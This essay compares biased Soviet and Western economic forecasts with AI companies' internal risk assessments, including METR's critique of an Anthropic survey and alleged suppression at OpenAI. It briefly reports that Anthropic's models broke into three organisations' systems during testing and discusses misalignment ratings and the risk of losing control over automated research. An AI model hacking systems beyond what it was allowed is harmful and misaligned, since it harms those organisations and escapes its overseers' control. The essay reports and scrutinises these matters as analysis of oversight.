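In January 1964 the CIA announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests caused much of the drop, but the recovery was weak. One of the agency's economists admitted that the sudden change, "like a horse going lame", had surprised him. At first the CIA blamed military spending, as Artemov and Vodichev do. By 1970 its analysts had dropped this explanation because, by their figures, the military's share of GNP was falling in the 1950s, when the economy was still growing fast.

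Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist who had been cautiously optimistic in 1961, worked out a better explanation. Suppose labour and capital count equally towards growth, the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and productivity does not improve. Output can then grow by 5 per cent a year only if the capital stock grows by 9 per cent, and sustaining that requires investment to grow about as fast. If investment starts at 25 per cent of output, its share rises to 36 per cent after ten years and 53 per cent after twenty, at the expense of consumption. Bergson concluded that the Soviet Union could not sustain fast growth by investing ever more. It needed higher productivity, and productivity growth was slowing sharply.

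In July 1977 the CIA forecast that the Soviet economy would grow by 2 to 3.5 per cent a year in the 1980s. Many specialists thought this was too low, but it proved too high. *Economists, Soviet Growth Slowdown and the Collapse* (Kontorovich, 2001) finds that economists persistently overpredicted Soviet growth and failed to foresee that it would virtually end around 1980. According to Trachtenberg, Kontorovich thought the CIA had done better than other analysts.

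American forecasters therefore shared some of the optimism of 1961, though the party promised much more than they expected. After 1964 they lowered their expectations and published their reasons. Censorship cannot fully explain why Soviet planners were slower to do so, because Soviet economists were publishing the same diagnosis. The published version of Trachtenberg's study, *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), cites the academician Nemchinov, who argued in 1964 that the system needed far-reaching liberalisation. In 1965 Kosygin himself called making capital more productive the "central problem". Soviet authors could say that the old growth model was exhausted, but they found it much harder to publish a forecast, with dates, of what would happen if nothing changed.

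### Samuelson's overtaking dates

Paul Samuelson's *Economics* was the leading American textbook of the period. In 1961 he put Soviet output at about half the American level. Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, used his graph of projected Soviet and American output to find two years in which Soviet output might catch up, one assuming slow American growth and the other fast. The dates for 1980 in the table come from Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010).

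| Edition | Earlier date | Later date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23–36 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 | 10–28 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 | 18–35 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22–32 |

Samuelson brought the date forward in his 1967 edition, although people often say he kept pushing it back. He also wrote there that American growth since 1960 had been at the top of his range and Soviet growth perhaps at the bottom. He attributed the Soviet result to bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week, and the 1970 edition mentioned the weather again. He had based both of his 1961 dates on the fastest Soviet growth he thought reasonable, so neither allowed for fast American growth combined with slow Soviet growth.

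Campbell McConnell's rival textbook had an even stranger record. In 1963 he put Soviet output at half the American level and said it was growing two to three times as fast. He repeated the growth claim through at least ten editions, yet in 1990 Soviet output was still half the American level. If American output had grown by 3 per cent a year and Soviet output by 6, the Soviet economy would have been slightly larger than the American one by then.

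Neither author worked for the Soviet government, and political sympathy does not explain the error well. Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, whose textbooks were further to the left, avoided it because they described Soviet institutions in more detail and relied less on a simple model. Samuelson's model assumed that both economies used their resources efficiently, so the Soviet Union had to grow faster because it invested a larger share of its output. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* reports that the economist Brad DeLong has defended this reasoning as a fair use of the standard growth theory of the time, and disputes his argument. His defence is more persuasive for 1961 than for 1980, when textbook authors could see two decades of results.

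Levy and Peart suspect that the textbook writers were protecting economics. Economists had only one model of central planning, and a failed forecast would have discredited the theory they taught, so they were tempted to blame the weather. In their first article, Levy and Peart called the evidence from Samuelson anecdotal. *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) extended the research to other textbooks and found that between 1960 and 1980 they overestimated Soviet growth and played down the uncertainty. Levy and Peart attribute the optimism partly to the assumption of efficiency. It is harder to show that the writers were also defending their profession, since someone who sincerely trusts a model will also look for outside reasons when it fails.

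Western economists were sometimes too pessimistic. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*, recalls that they feared long stagnation in America at the end of the war, and that later forecasters expected food production to fall behind population. But the world's population doubled between 1961 and 2000, and calories per head rose by 24 per cent. Fogel calls these forecasts "uniformly too pessimistic".

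### The dispute over the CIA

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted to abolish the CIA after the Cold War, partly because of its work on the Soviet economy. He said the agency had "hugely overestimated" the economy's size and growth for decades, and had thought it was about three times as large as it was. He also said CIA analysts had reported soaring growth when he could see in 1979 that growth was ending.

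The charge about growth is mostly wrong. The CIA had been reporting a slowdown since 1964, and Moynihan's own 1979 article used figures much like the agency's. Outside economists who reviewed the record for a congressional committee in 1991 judged most of the CIA's reports on Soviet growth up to 1988 satisfactory, a finding the agency often cites. They also found flaws in its methods, especially for comparing the size of the Soviet and US economies.

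That comparison depends heavily on which country's prices are used. In 1955 Soviet GNP was 27 per cent of American GNP with both valued in rubles, but 53 per cent in dollars. Each country made more of what was cheap at home, so each looked larger at the other's prices. The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two, which was 38 per cent for 1955. Its figure for 1983 was 55 per cent, which its analysts called an upper bound because they had not fully allowed for the poor quality of Soviet goods. Noren, a former CIA analyst, argues in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that realistic corrections would not bring a ratio of 50 per cent below 40. Moynihan's claim would reduce the 1983 figure to about 18 per cent. Noren is defending his old office, but nobody has produced strong evidence for a number that low.

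He admits that the agency exaggerated the Soviet oil crisis, was late to notice that military spending had slowed, and was reluctant to believe that economic trouble would transform the political system. The agency made the Soviet Union look too weak on oil and too strong on arms, so a single wish to please does not explain its record. *The CIA Vindicated*, in The National Interest, also defends the agency but says it pursued "false precision" in trying to decide whether growth was 2 or 2.5 per cent.

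Noren also says the CIA had no policy of its own to defend. In 1982 its analysts told the Reagan administration that sanctions would not stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The finding reached Reagan, though he extended the sanctions anyway.

The agency's customers did influence which figures it produced. Officials used its estimates of what Soviet forces would cost in dollars to argue for larger American defence budgets. In the early 1980s, a senior CIA official who distrusted these estimates tried to abolish them, but the Pentagon and Congress made the agency resume them. Demand weakened once Soviet military spending began to fall, and the agency stopped producing them. A sponsor can therefore distort the overall picture without changing any estimate, by requesting only those that help its case.

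### East Germany, Bulgaria and China

The communist governments of East Germany and Bulgaria organised forecasting more thoroughly than Moscow did. Bestuzhev-Lada writes that from 1968 both had forecasting commissions attached to the Politburo and the prime minister. Nearly every ministry and district had a forecasting department, as did the largest enterprises, and many universities had professors of forecasting. Reformers in Moscow tried and failed to set up similar commissions between 1967 and 1970.

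He says that in both countries the forecasters, planners and leaders continued to work separately. If he is right, Moscow would have gained little by copying those countries' commissions. But he was at most a visitor to these systems, and he gives no example of a forecast that an East German minister ignored. He also says the East German service ran until 1991, although East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

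Demographers' forecasts of births in China can be checked. The government limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 and allowed all couples two from 2016. In 2014 Zhai Zhenwu, a prominent demographer in Beijing, calculated that lifting the limit all at once could produce nearly 50 million births in the peak year. Yi Fuxian, a critic of the policy at the University of Wisconsin, argued that the real danger was too few births. The authorities kept his book off the mainland market in 2007, but a Beijing publisher issued it in 2013.

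A Chinese government plan published in January 2017 put fertility in 2020 at 1.8 children per woman and the population in 2030 at 1.45 billion. Fertility in 2020 was actually about 1.3, and births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to 12 million in 2020. The population began to shrink in 2022 after peaking at a little over 1.41 billion. As in Soviet plans, the figures were goals as well as expectations.

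High forecasts of births suited the government both before it changed the policy in 2016, when they justified keeping the limit, and afterwards, when they suggested that relaxing it would be enough. The forecasters may also have made an honest mistake, since surveys of how many children people want often overstate how many they will have. Yi's book is better evidence of pressure, because the authorities kept its rival forecast from readers for six years.

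### Budget and growth forecasts in democracies

Elected governments publish forecasts of economic growth and of their own budgets, and they gain from optimism because a government that expects its deficit to disappear does not have to raise taxes. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares such forecasts with the results up to 2009 in 33 countries, of which 26 were European and the others were the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. In the table of average errors, a positive figure means that the forecasts were too optimistic.

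| Years ahead | Budget balance (per cent of GDP) | Growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Errors tend to grow the further ahead a forecast looks, but here the bias grew too. Frankel thinks this is because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. American and British budget forecasts three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' average deficit, which means both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

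The growth forecasts were worst in booms. For each percentage point that output was above its long-run trend, the three-year-ahead forecast was too high by a further 0.67 points. Officials seem to have treated booms as permanent, much as Soviet planners did with the growth of the 1950s. They also tended to treat slumps as temporary. Each percentage point of missing growth worsens the budget balance by about half a per cent of GDP.

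Part of the measured bias may be bad luck. Many of the European series cover only 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis accounts for a large share of the three-year errors. But forecasts were too optimistic before the crisis as well. Frankel cites earlier studies that found growth forecasts too high by about 0.6 percentage points a year in Italy and 0.7 in Japan. In 2001 the White House predicted surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

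Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. Frankel found that this rule made their forecasts more optimistic in booms, apparently because a government could comply on paper by forecasting a smaller deficit. In the five years before countries joined, their growth forecasts were too high but their budget forecasts were not. They needed an acceptable actual deficit to be admitted, so an optimistic forecast would not have helped.

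The newer *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, which follows up this research with data mostly from 1999 to 2011, describes the same behaviour. Most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast every year that they would soon be below it, until the crisis of 2010 and sometimes during it. By contrast, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets, and Chile, which keeps politicians out of its forecasting, underestimated its growth.

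Soviet plans look no worse than this when judged against official results. In the two plans for 1971–80, growth fell short of the target by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points a year on official figures, but by 3.3 to 3.8 points on Khanin's estimates. Some of the gap was deliberate, since these were targets, but much of it appears only in estimates made outside the statistical office.

### Reported growth and lights at night

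Governments can hide a failed forecast by reporting growth that did not happen. To test how common this is, the economist Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with changes in night-time brightness, measured by satellite, in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Countries usually get brighter at night as they become richer, and officials cannot easily falsify the satellite data. He published the results in 2022.

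For the same increase in night-time light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstated annual growth by about 35 per cent, so one growing at 3 per cent would report about 4. In the early 1960s, official Soviet growth exceeded the CIA's later estimate by a similar proportion.

Lights are a rough measure of output. A new bank may add as much to GDP as a new steelworks while giving off far less light, and sensors cannot distinguish between very bright places. If autocracies tend to grow in ways that produce less light, the method will make accurate figures look inflated. The gap remained when Martínez accounted for differences in economic structure, urbanisation and electricity supply. He also found more exaggeration where governments had more reason to exaggerate, and differences in lighting would not easily explain that pattern. But 35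 per cent is an average, so it does not show that any particular government lied.

### What required censorship or fear

Long-range forecasts were also too optimistic outside the Soviet Union. American textbook authors extended favourable trends for too long, and elected governments adjusted forecasts to meet their own rules. Soviet officials could have done both without a secret police force to pressure them, and some of the excess in the party's 1961 promises probably had the same ordinary causes.

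Coercion mattered more after somebody had noticed the error. Samuelson's readers could buy Heilbroner's book instead, and Moynihan could attack the CIA in the newspapers, even with a poor argument. Bazarov had no such opportunity when growth slowed as he had predicted. Democracies also have officials who flatter ministers and offices that withhold papers, but their governments find it much harder to stop other people from publishing different figures.

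Moscow also could not control what foreigners published about its results. After Soviet statisticians stopped reporting infant mortality, two American researchers, Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach, pieced together the evidence they could find and reported in 1980 that the rate had risen by more than half during the 1970s. The *Washington Post* put their study on its front page.

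## Do in-house AI risk assessments show the same distortions?

Most of the leading AI companies work in countries where anyone may publish a competing estimate, as Davis and Feshbach did with Soviet infant mortality. But the companies' own staff write the main assessments of how dangerous their models are, and the companies hold much of the evidence. Outsiders can publicly dispute an assessment, but usually without having seen the tests.

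### Who writes an assessment and who signs it

Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks outside experts it trusts for comments. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop and release based on it.

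The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive the report. They have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks its competitors create anyway. A finding that a model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds calls for extra precautions, such as much stronger security, so the people who write the report know that such a finding will require extra money and time.

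Gosplan could report frankly on a minister's failures, but it was much less free to judge Stalin's own policy. A company's risk specialists face the same constraint, because they are judging the main policy of the chief executive, who has the final word on their report.

Other companies divide the authority differently. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

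### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. One of its four subjects was automated research. A model that could do nearly all the work of scientists and engineers might speed up technology so much that it upset the balance of power between countries, or that people lost control of the models. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" because its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still far from doing that work.

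Anthropic's own tests no longer gave much support for this. On one set of research problems, the model got the highest possible score, or close to it, on most tasks. On another, based on the work of Anthropic's researchers, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score below 0.6 would rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The test could therefore no longer rule this out, although the score didn't prove that the model was that good.

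The rating therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with improvements to the software around it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this part of the March 2026 report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how the survey reached that result. Five of the 16 respondents had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and later wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

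The design of the question did more damage than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent had to choose the same answer. The result would have been the same if everyone who chose it had thought the chance was 45 per cent, so the survey could not show that employees thought the chance was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent or letting people write in any figure.

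The wording also suggested the convenient answer to staff. The survey opened with a statement that it was a main input for ruling in or out "ASL-4", a higher level in the company's safety scheme. The key question was under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Anthropic contacted only the five employees who said yes, so it checked for mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four of the 16 had misread the question. Two thought it was easier than it was and wrongly answered yes, while two thought it was harder and wrongly answered no. These mistakes would cancel out in the count of yes answers. Questioning only those who said yes would correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two, making the count too low even if every conversation was fair. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries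 of what they had said.

METR also objected to the reasoning because models do not have to replace every researcher to be dangerous. If models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Much of that evidence came after Anthropic's February report, and METR (2026) wrote in its May summary that on Anthropic's original evidence alone it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. Kondratiev had made the same kind of complaint about Gosplan's growth figures in 1927. Anthropic's rating seems to have been correct, but readers had no good reason to believe it when the report came out.

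### What Anthropic changed

METR wrote a second version of its review to account for two corrections it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered, and would restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the software improvements but the report had left out. Neither correction affected the rating.

In its next report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to a Webull news story, it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. It had also added a test that, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those an earlier model could handle reliably. The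 best internal model scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

By then, thezvi writes, substantial numbers of the company's engineers thought that AI could perhaps replace junior employees within several months. The February rating had depended on a similar question, but the policy's threshold was now much higher. In a 2025 version, the lower of two thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level work. Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy page that, as of 10 February 2026, it was finding this increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so took judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it brought in a new policy, which referred instead to automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams. Under the July version,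 the threshold is met only if a model can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

Soviet ministries did something similar in December 1979, when they lowered the plans of enterprises that were about to miss them. But Anthropic publishes each change with a log of what it altered, so anyone can see that the threshold changed. It had also promised to write a report on sabotage risk for each new frontier model clearly more capable than an earlier one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so part of the extra work went ahead anyway. thezvi still expects any leading company to rewrite a threshold, or find some other way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

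### Distortion or ordinary error?

The February case shows little sign of suppression. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR also learned about the missing answer from Anthropic.

The survey fits the description of optimistic drift much better. At first, 11 of the 16 employees answered "unlikely". After the follow-up it was 15, with one missing, and in the published report nobody believed that the model met the threshold. Each step moved the result towards the answer that suited the company. The flaws METR found in the wording, the follow-up and the counting also all made the risk look smaller. But these flaws come from one survey, so they are not independent, and a reviewer checking a claim of low risk will mostly look for reasons the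 risk might be higher. Haste could explain the badly designed question and the miscount. But if five employees had answered "unlikely" and eleven something else, somebody would probably have asked whether the survey was any good before the result went into the report.

Self-censorship is possible too, but only the five employees know whether they changed their minds or gave way to a colleague.

A second mistake in the February report was of a different kind and looks like an honest error, comparable to the planners' failure to foresee oil in Western Siberia. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap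 when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it disclosed the gap and raised the February rating to "low", whereas Soviet statisticians did not go back and announce that an earlier official verdict had been too favourable.

Ratings rose from one edition to the next, whereas they should have fallen if they were drifting towards what the company wanted. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating for misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, also went from "very low" to "low".

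Nobody can say how large these changes were, because the ratings have no numbers attached. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although the February table had "very low". The confusion is understandable, since Anthropic used both terms for the same risk in February. If "very low" meant, say, a chance of less than one in a thousand over the next year, readers could compare editions and, after enough of them, check how accurate the ratings had been. Without a number, the rating has the same defect as the Soviet forecasts that Bestuzhev-Lada called "froth".

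### OpenAI's economists

WIRED published an accusation of outright suppression in December 2025, summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI had allegedly become "more guarded" about releasing its economists' negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and at least two employees had left over this.

One of them was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The other was not named. WIRED relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. OpenAI replied that its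 economists still publish rigorous analysis that is useful for policy.

The chain of command gives some support to the accusation. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reportedly answers to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and made his name in political damage control. An economist who works under the executive responsible for the company's reputation can guess which findings will be welcome without being told. Chatterji's team had recently reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but a company that published five studies of time saved and withheld five studies of jobs lost would mislead its readers even if every published figure were accurate.

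After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is reasonable for an executive to want, but Bestuzhev-Lada thought a similar expectation had led Soviet forecasters to leave problems out. Economists can measure job losses long before anyone knows what to do about them.

Miles Brundage's earlier departure from OpenAI, in October 2024, is weaker evidence of distortion than it first seems. Brundage, who led a team preparing for highly capable AI, complained that the limits on publishing had "become too much". He explained that OpenAI had become so prominent that people reviewed its work from many different angles. Such review would also delay favourable papers. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and reassigning its economists.

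The accusation against OpenAI is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for METR's findings on Anthropic. METR's review lets readers compare the survey's questions with the published result. Nobody has compared an economist's draft with the version OpenAI released, and Gizmodo does not identify a specific study that the company blocked. Kushnirsky's account of Ukraine lacks the same kinds of evidence.

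### Grades for nine companies

The AI Safety Index covers more companies in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators. Six concern risk assessment, including whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, whether it tries hard enough to bring those abilities out, and whether outsiders test the model before release. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F on each group of indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

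| Company | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades measure effort and openness, so a company could test thoroughly, earn a C+ and still reach the wrong conclusion without the index showing it. Low grades are also hard to interpret, because only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and a company that tests in private and publishes nothing may look much like one that does not test. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Some of the experts also campaign for stricter control of AI, so they are unlikely to grade generously, though this does not make their grades wrong.

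The index does help put the February case in proportion. METR could find the flaws in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic published a report and shared the questions. Counting known errors would therefore make the most open company look the worst. Such a count would miss errors at companies that disclose less, just as it would miss errors in Soviet forecasts that were too vague to check.

### Where the Soviet comparison holds and where it fails

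An AI researcher who gives a gloomy assessment risks far less than Groman or Kvitkin did. Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which checks AI companies' claims. Steven Adler, another OpenAI researcher, resigned and then publicly called the race between the companies a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). An AI company can't keep a former employee from publishing for years, as the Soviet state could with a dismissed economist, but it can enforce secrecy agreements. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns.

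When staff are free to leave, their departures can skew the assessments made by those who remain. Fortune reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024. If the most worried people left, the remaining staff would be more optimistic on average. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups' assessments, so this is only a suspicion.

Competitors can push an AI company to disclose bad news, a pressure Gosplan never faced from a rival planning office. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The first incident had happened in April. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company that Anthropic began to look through its records on 23 July, two days after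 OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

Competition also creates pressure in the other direction. OpenAI's staff reportedly had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its 2024 launch. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument may be correct, but it also gives a company a reason to continue whatever its assessment finds.

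Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and the threat of damages gives these companies a good reason to look for dangers early. But a frank written warning could become evidence against the company that wrote it, so its lawyers may prefer vague wording.

Financial incentives are worse at AI companies than they were at Gosplan. Gosplan officials owned no part of the steel industry, whereas employees of an AI company may hold shares in it, and the model they assess brings in the revenue that pays them. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but the company has no equivalent rule for the employees who write the report or the executives who approve it.

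The most useful difference may be that in-house AI forecasts cover shorter periods. Anthropic's survey asked about the next three months, and the company publishes its reports at least twice a year, so the people who made a mistake are usually still there when it comes to light, whereas Soviet long-range planners seldom were. This helps much less with the worst risks. A catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year will probably not happen in the next ten years, and if it doesn't, an assessor who called the chance negligible will look as accurate as one who estimated it correctly.

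### Do companies exaggerate the danger instead?

Some critics believe the bias runs the other way, toward overstating risk. A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. The company may also hope for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Gizmodo notes that officials in the Trump administration have dismissed warnings from Anthropic and others as fear-mongering.

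The comparison has some merit. Soviet inventors promised more when the state was funding research, and AI companies are always raising money. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, but only if their main competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Such a statement can earn a company a reputation for responsibility without requiring it to give anything up.

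But exaggerating risks can hurt a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The theory about regulation also fits some companies poorly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main backers of a political fund that treats most AI safety rules as an obstacle to innovation.

The February report does not read like an advertisement either. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as unable to manage a week of loosely defined work, and its staff found the model lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased model, "Model 2", as only "somewhat more capable" than its predecessor, though disclosing the model at all could be taken as a boast.

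The two charges are compatible because a company, like a Soviet ministry, says different things for different purposes. It gains when investors believe its next model will transform science and when regulators believe its current model is under control. Comparing what a company tells investors about a model with what it writes about that model in its risk report the same month would test both charges.

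## Does independence make assessors more accurate?

Anthropic's chief executive has the final word on a report about the risks of his own company's models. One remedy is to have people who do not answer to him make the assessment, or at least check it. Governments have tried this with their forecasts, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Fiscal councils

A fiscal council is a public body, separate from the finance ministry, that produces or checks the forecasts behind a government's budget. The Netherlands has had one since 1945 and the United States since 1974, but two-thirds of the 39 councils operating at the end of 2016 had started after 2007. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the government must use the council's forecast. In some other countries, it must either accept the council's view or publicly explain why it disagrees. Many councils can only publish their opinion.

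*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) compares 27 EU governments' forecasts for the following year with the actual outcomes, using a series that began in 1999. The country had a fiscal council in about 100 cases and did not in about 250. The table shows the difference in error associated with having a council, so a negative number is an improvement. The budget figures exclude interest payments.

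| Error | Simple difference | Adjusted estimate | Rough 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth (percentage points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.2 |
| Optimism about the budget (per cent of GDP) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.8 to +0.3 |
| Size of growth error, in either direction | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.6 to +1.1 |
| Size of budget error, in either direction | −0.75 | −1.1 | −2.3 to 0 |

The adjusted estimates compare each country with itself before and after it set up a council, and allow for debt, the state of the economy and how strict the budget rules were. The improvement in budget forecasts is large if it is real, since 1.1 per cent of GDP is about two-thirds of the average error. But all four ranges include zero or come very close to it. The evidence for growth forecasts is even weaker, and on one measure those forecasts got slightly worse.

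Budget forecasts may improve more than growth forecasts because fewer outsiders can challenge a government's budget figures. Banks and international bodies also forecast growth, so a finance minister who publishes a fanciful figure will look foolish. Few outsiders know enough about a government's spending to produce a rival budget forecast, but a council can. A company's assessment of its own AI model is closer to the budget case, because the company holds most of the evidence.

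Beetsma and colleagues also found that stricter budget rules were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts, and the statistical evidence for this was much stronger than for any of their findings about councils. Frankel had found the same pattern in the euro countries. The thresholds in AI companies' own policies create a similar temptation to make optimistic assessments.

### Do honest governments create the councils?

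Suppose one government forecasts its budget honestly and is too optimistic by 0.2 per cent of GDP on average, while its neighbour skews its forecasts and is too optimistic by 1 per cent. The honest government has little to fear from a fiscal council, so it sets one up. Anyone comparing the two countries would credit the council with an improvement of 0.8 per cent of GDP, even though it had no effect on the forecasts.

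Comparing each country with itself removes this kind of lasting difference. But it does not help when a new finance minister who wants honest figures creates a council and cleans up the forecasts in the same year. Beetsma and colleagues looked for a statistical way around this problem and did not find one. They also tried to compare home-grown councils with those created under EU law, which from 2011 pushed governments into creating councils that some might never have wanted. There were too few councils for this comparison to give a reliable answer. The researchers also could not tell whether legal independence or a protected budget made a council more effective.

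Governments can also create a council for show. VoxEU's *Debunking fiscal alchemy* describes an index that uses a council's design to judge whether its founders wanted a real check. The criteria include whether the council may examine forecast accuracy, can publish freely, and deals directly with the people who make the budget. *Improving fiscal performance through fiscal councils*, an OECD paper, expresses more confidence than Beetsma and colleagues that delegating economic forecasts to a council can reduce bias, but it too says the benefit depends on full autonomy and unrestricted publication.

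The same doubt about cause and effect will apply to AI. Anthropic invites outside reviewers and already has one of the best grades for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index. If its reports turn out to be more accurate than those of a company without outside reviewers, the reviewers may not be the reason.

### When independent forecasters make the same mistake

Using figures for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007, Pérez (2012) found in *Fiscal forecast errors* that international organisations forecast budgets no better than governments did, and that the organisations' forecasts were not free of political distortion. This may be because a government knows more about its own budget. An outside forecaster who wants to be accurate would then stay close to the official figure and pick up some of its bias along with the information.

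Britain has gone further than most countries in taking forecasts away from ministers. Since 2010 its Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecasts of growth and the budget. For years the office expected productivity growth to return to roughly its old rate, which didn't happen. It lowered its assumption sharply in 2017 and again in 2025. The Soviet planners of 1961 and 1985 had also expected a slowdown to end, but the British forecasters couldn't be fired for saying that it wouldn't. Their mistake seems to have been trusting the past too much. Independence can remove a forecaster's reason to please a sponsor, but it doesn't prevent the use of a bad model.

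The research on fiscal councils also covers only forecasts for the following year. Frankel's figures show more optimism in forecasts three years ahead than in those one year ahead, so a council might help more with longer forecasts, where there is more bias to remove. Nobody has tested this for forecasts ten or twenty years ahead.

### The US Energy Information Administration

In the spring of 1977, while President Carter was preparing an energy plan that assumed natural gas was running out, a study group at a federal energy research agency estimated that producers would supply far more gas if they could charge higher prices. The agency replaced the estimate with lower ones. The *Wall Street Journal* accused the government of suppressing good news, while officials maintained that the first figures were preliminary and wrong. Outsiders may not be able to tell a correction from suppression,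 and here the timing made the officials' explanation hard to believe.

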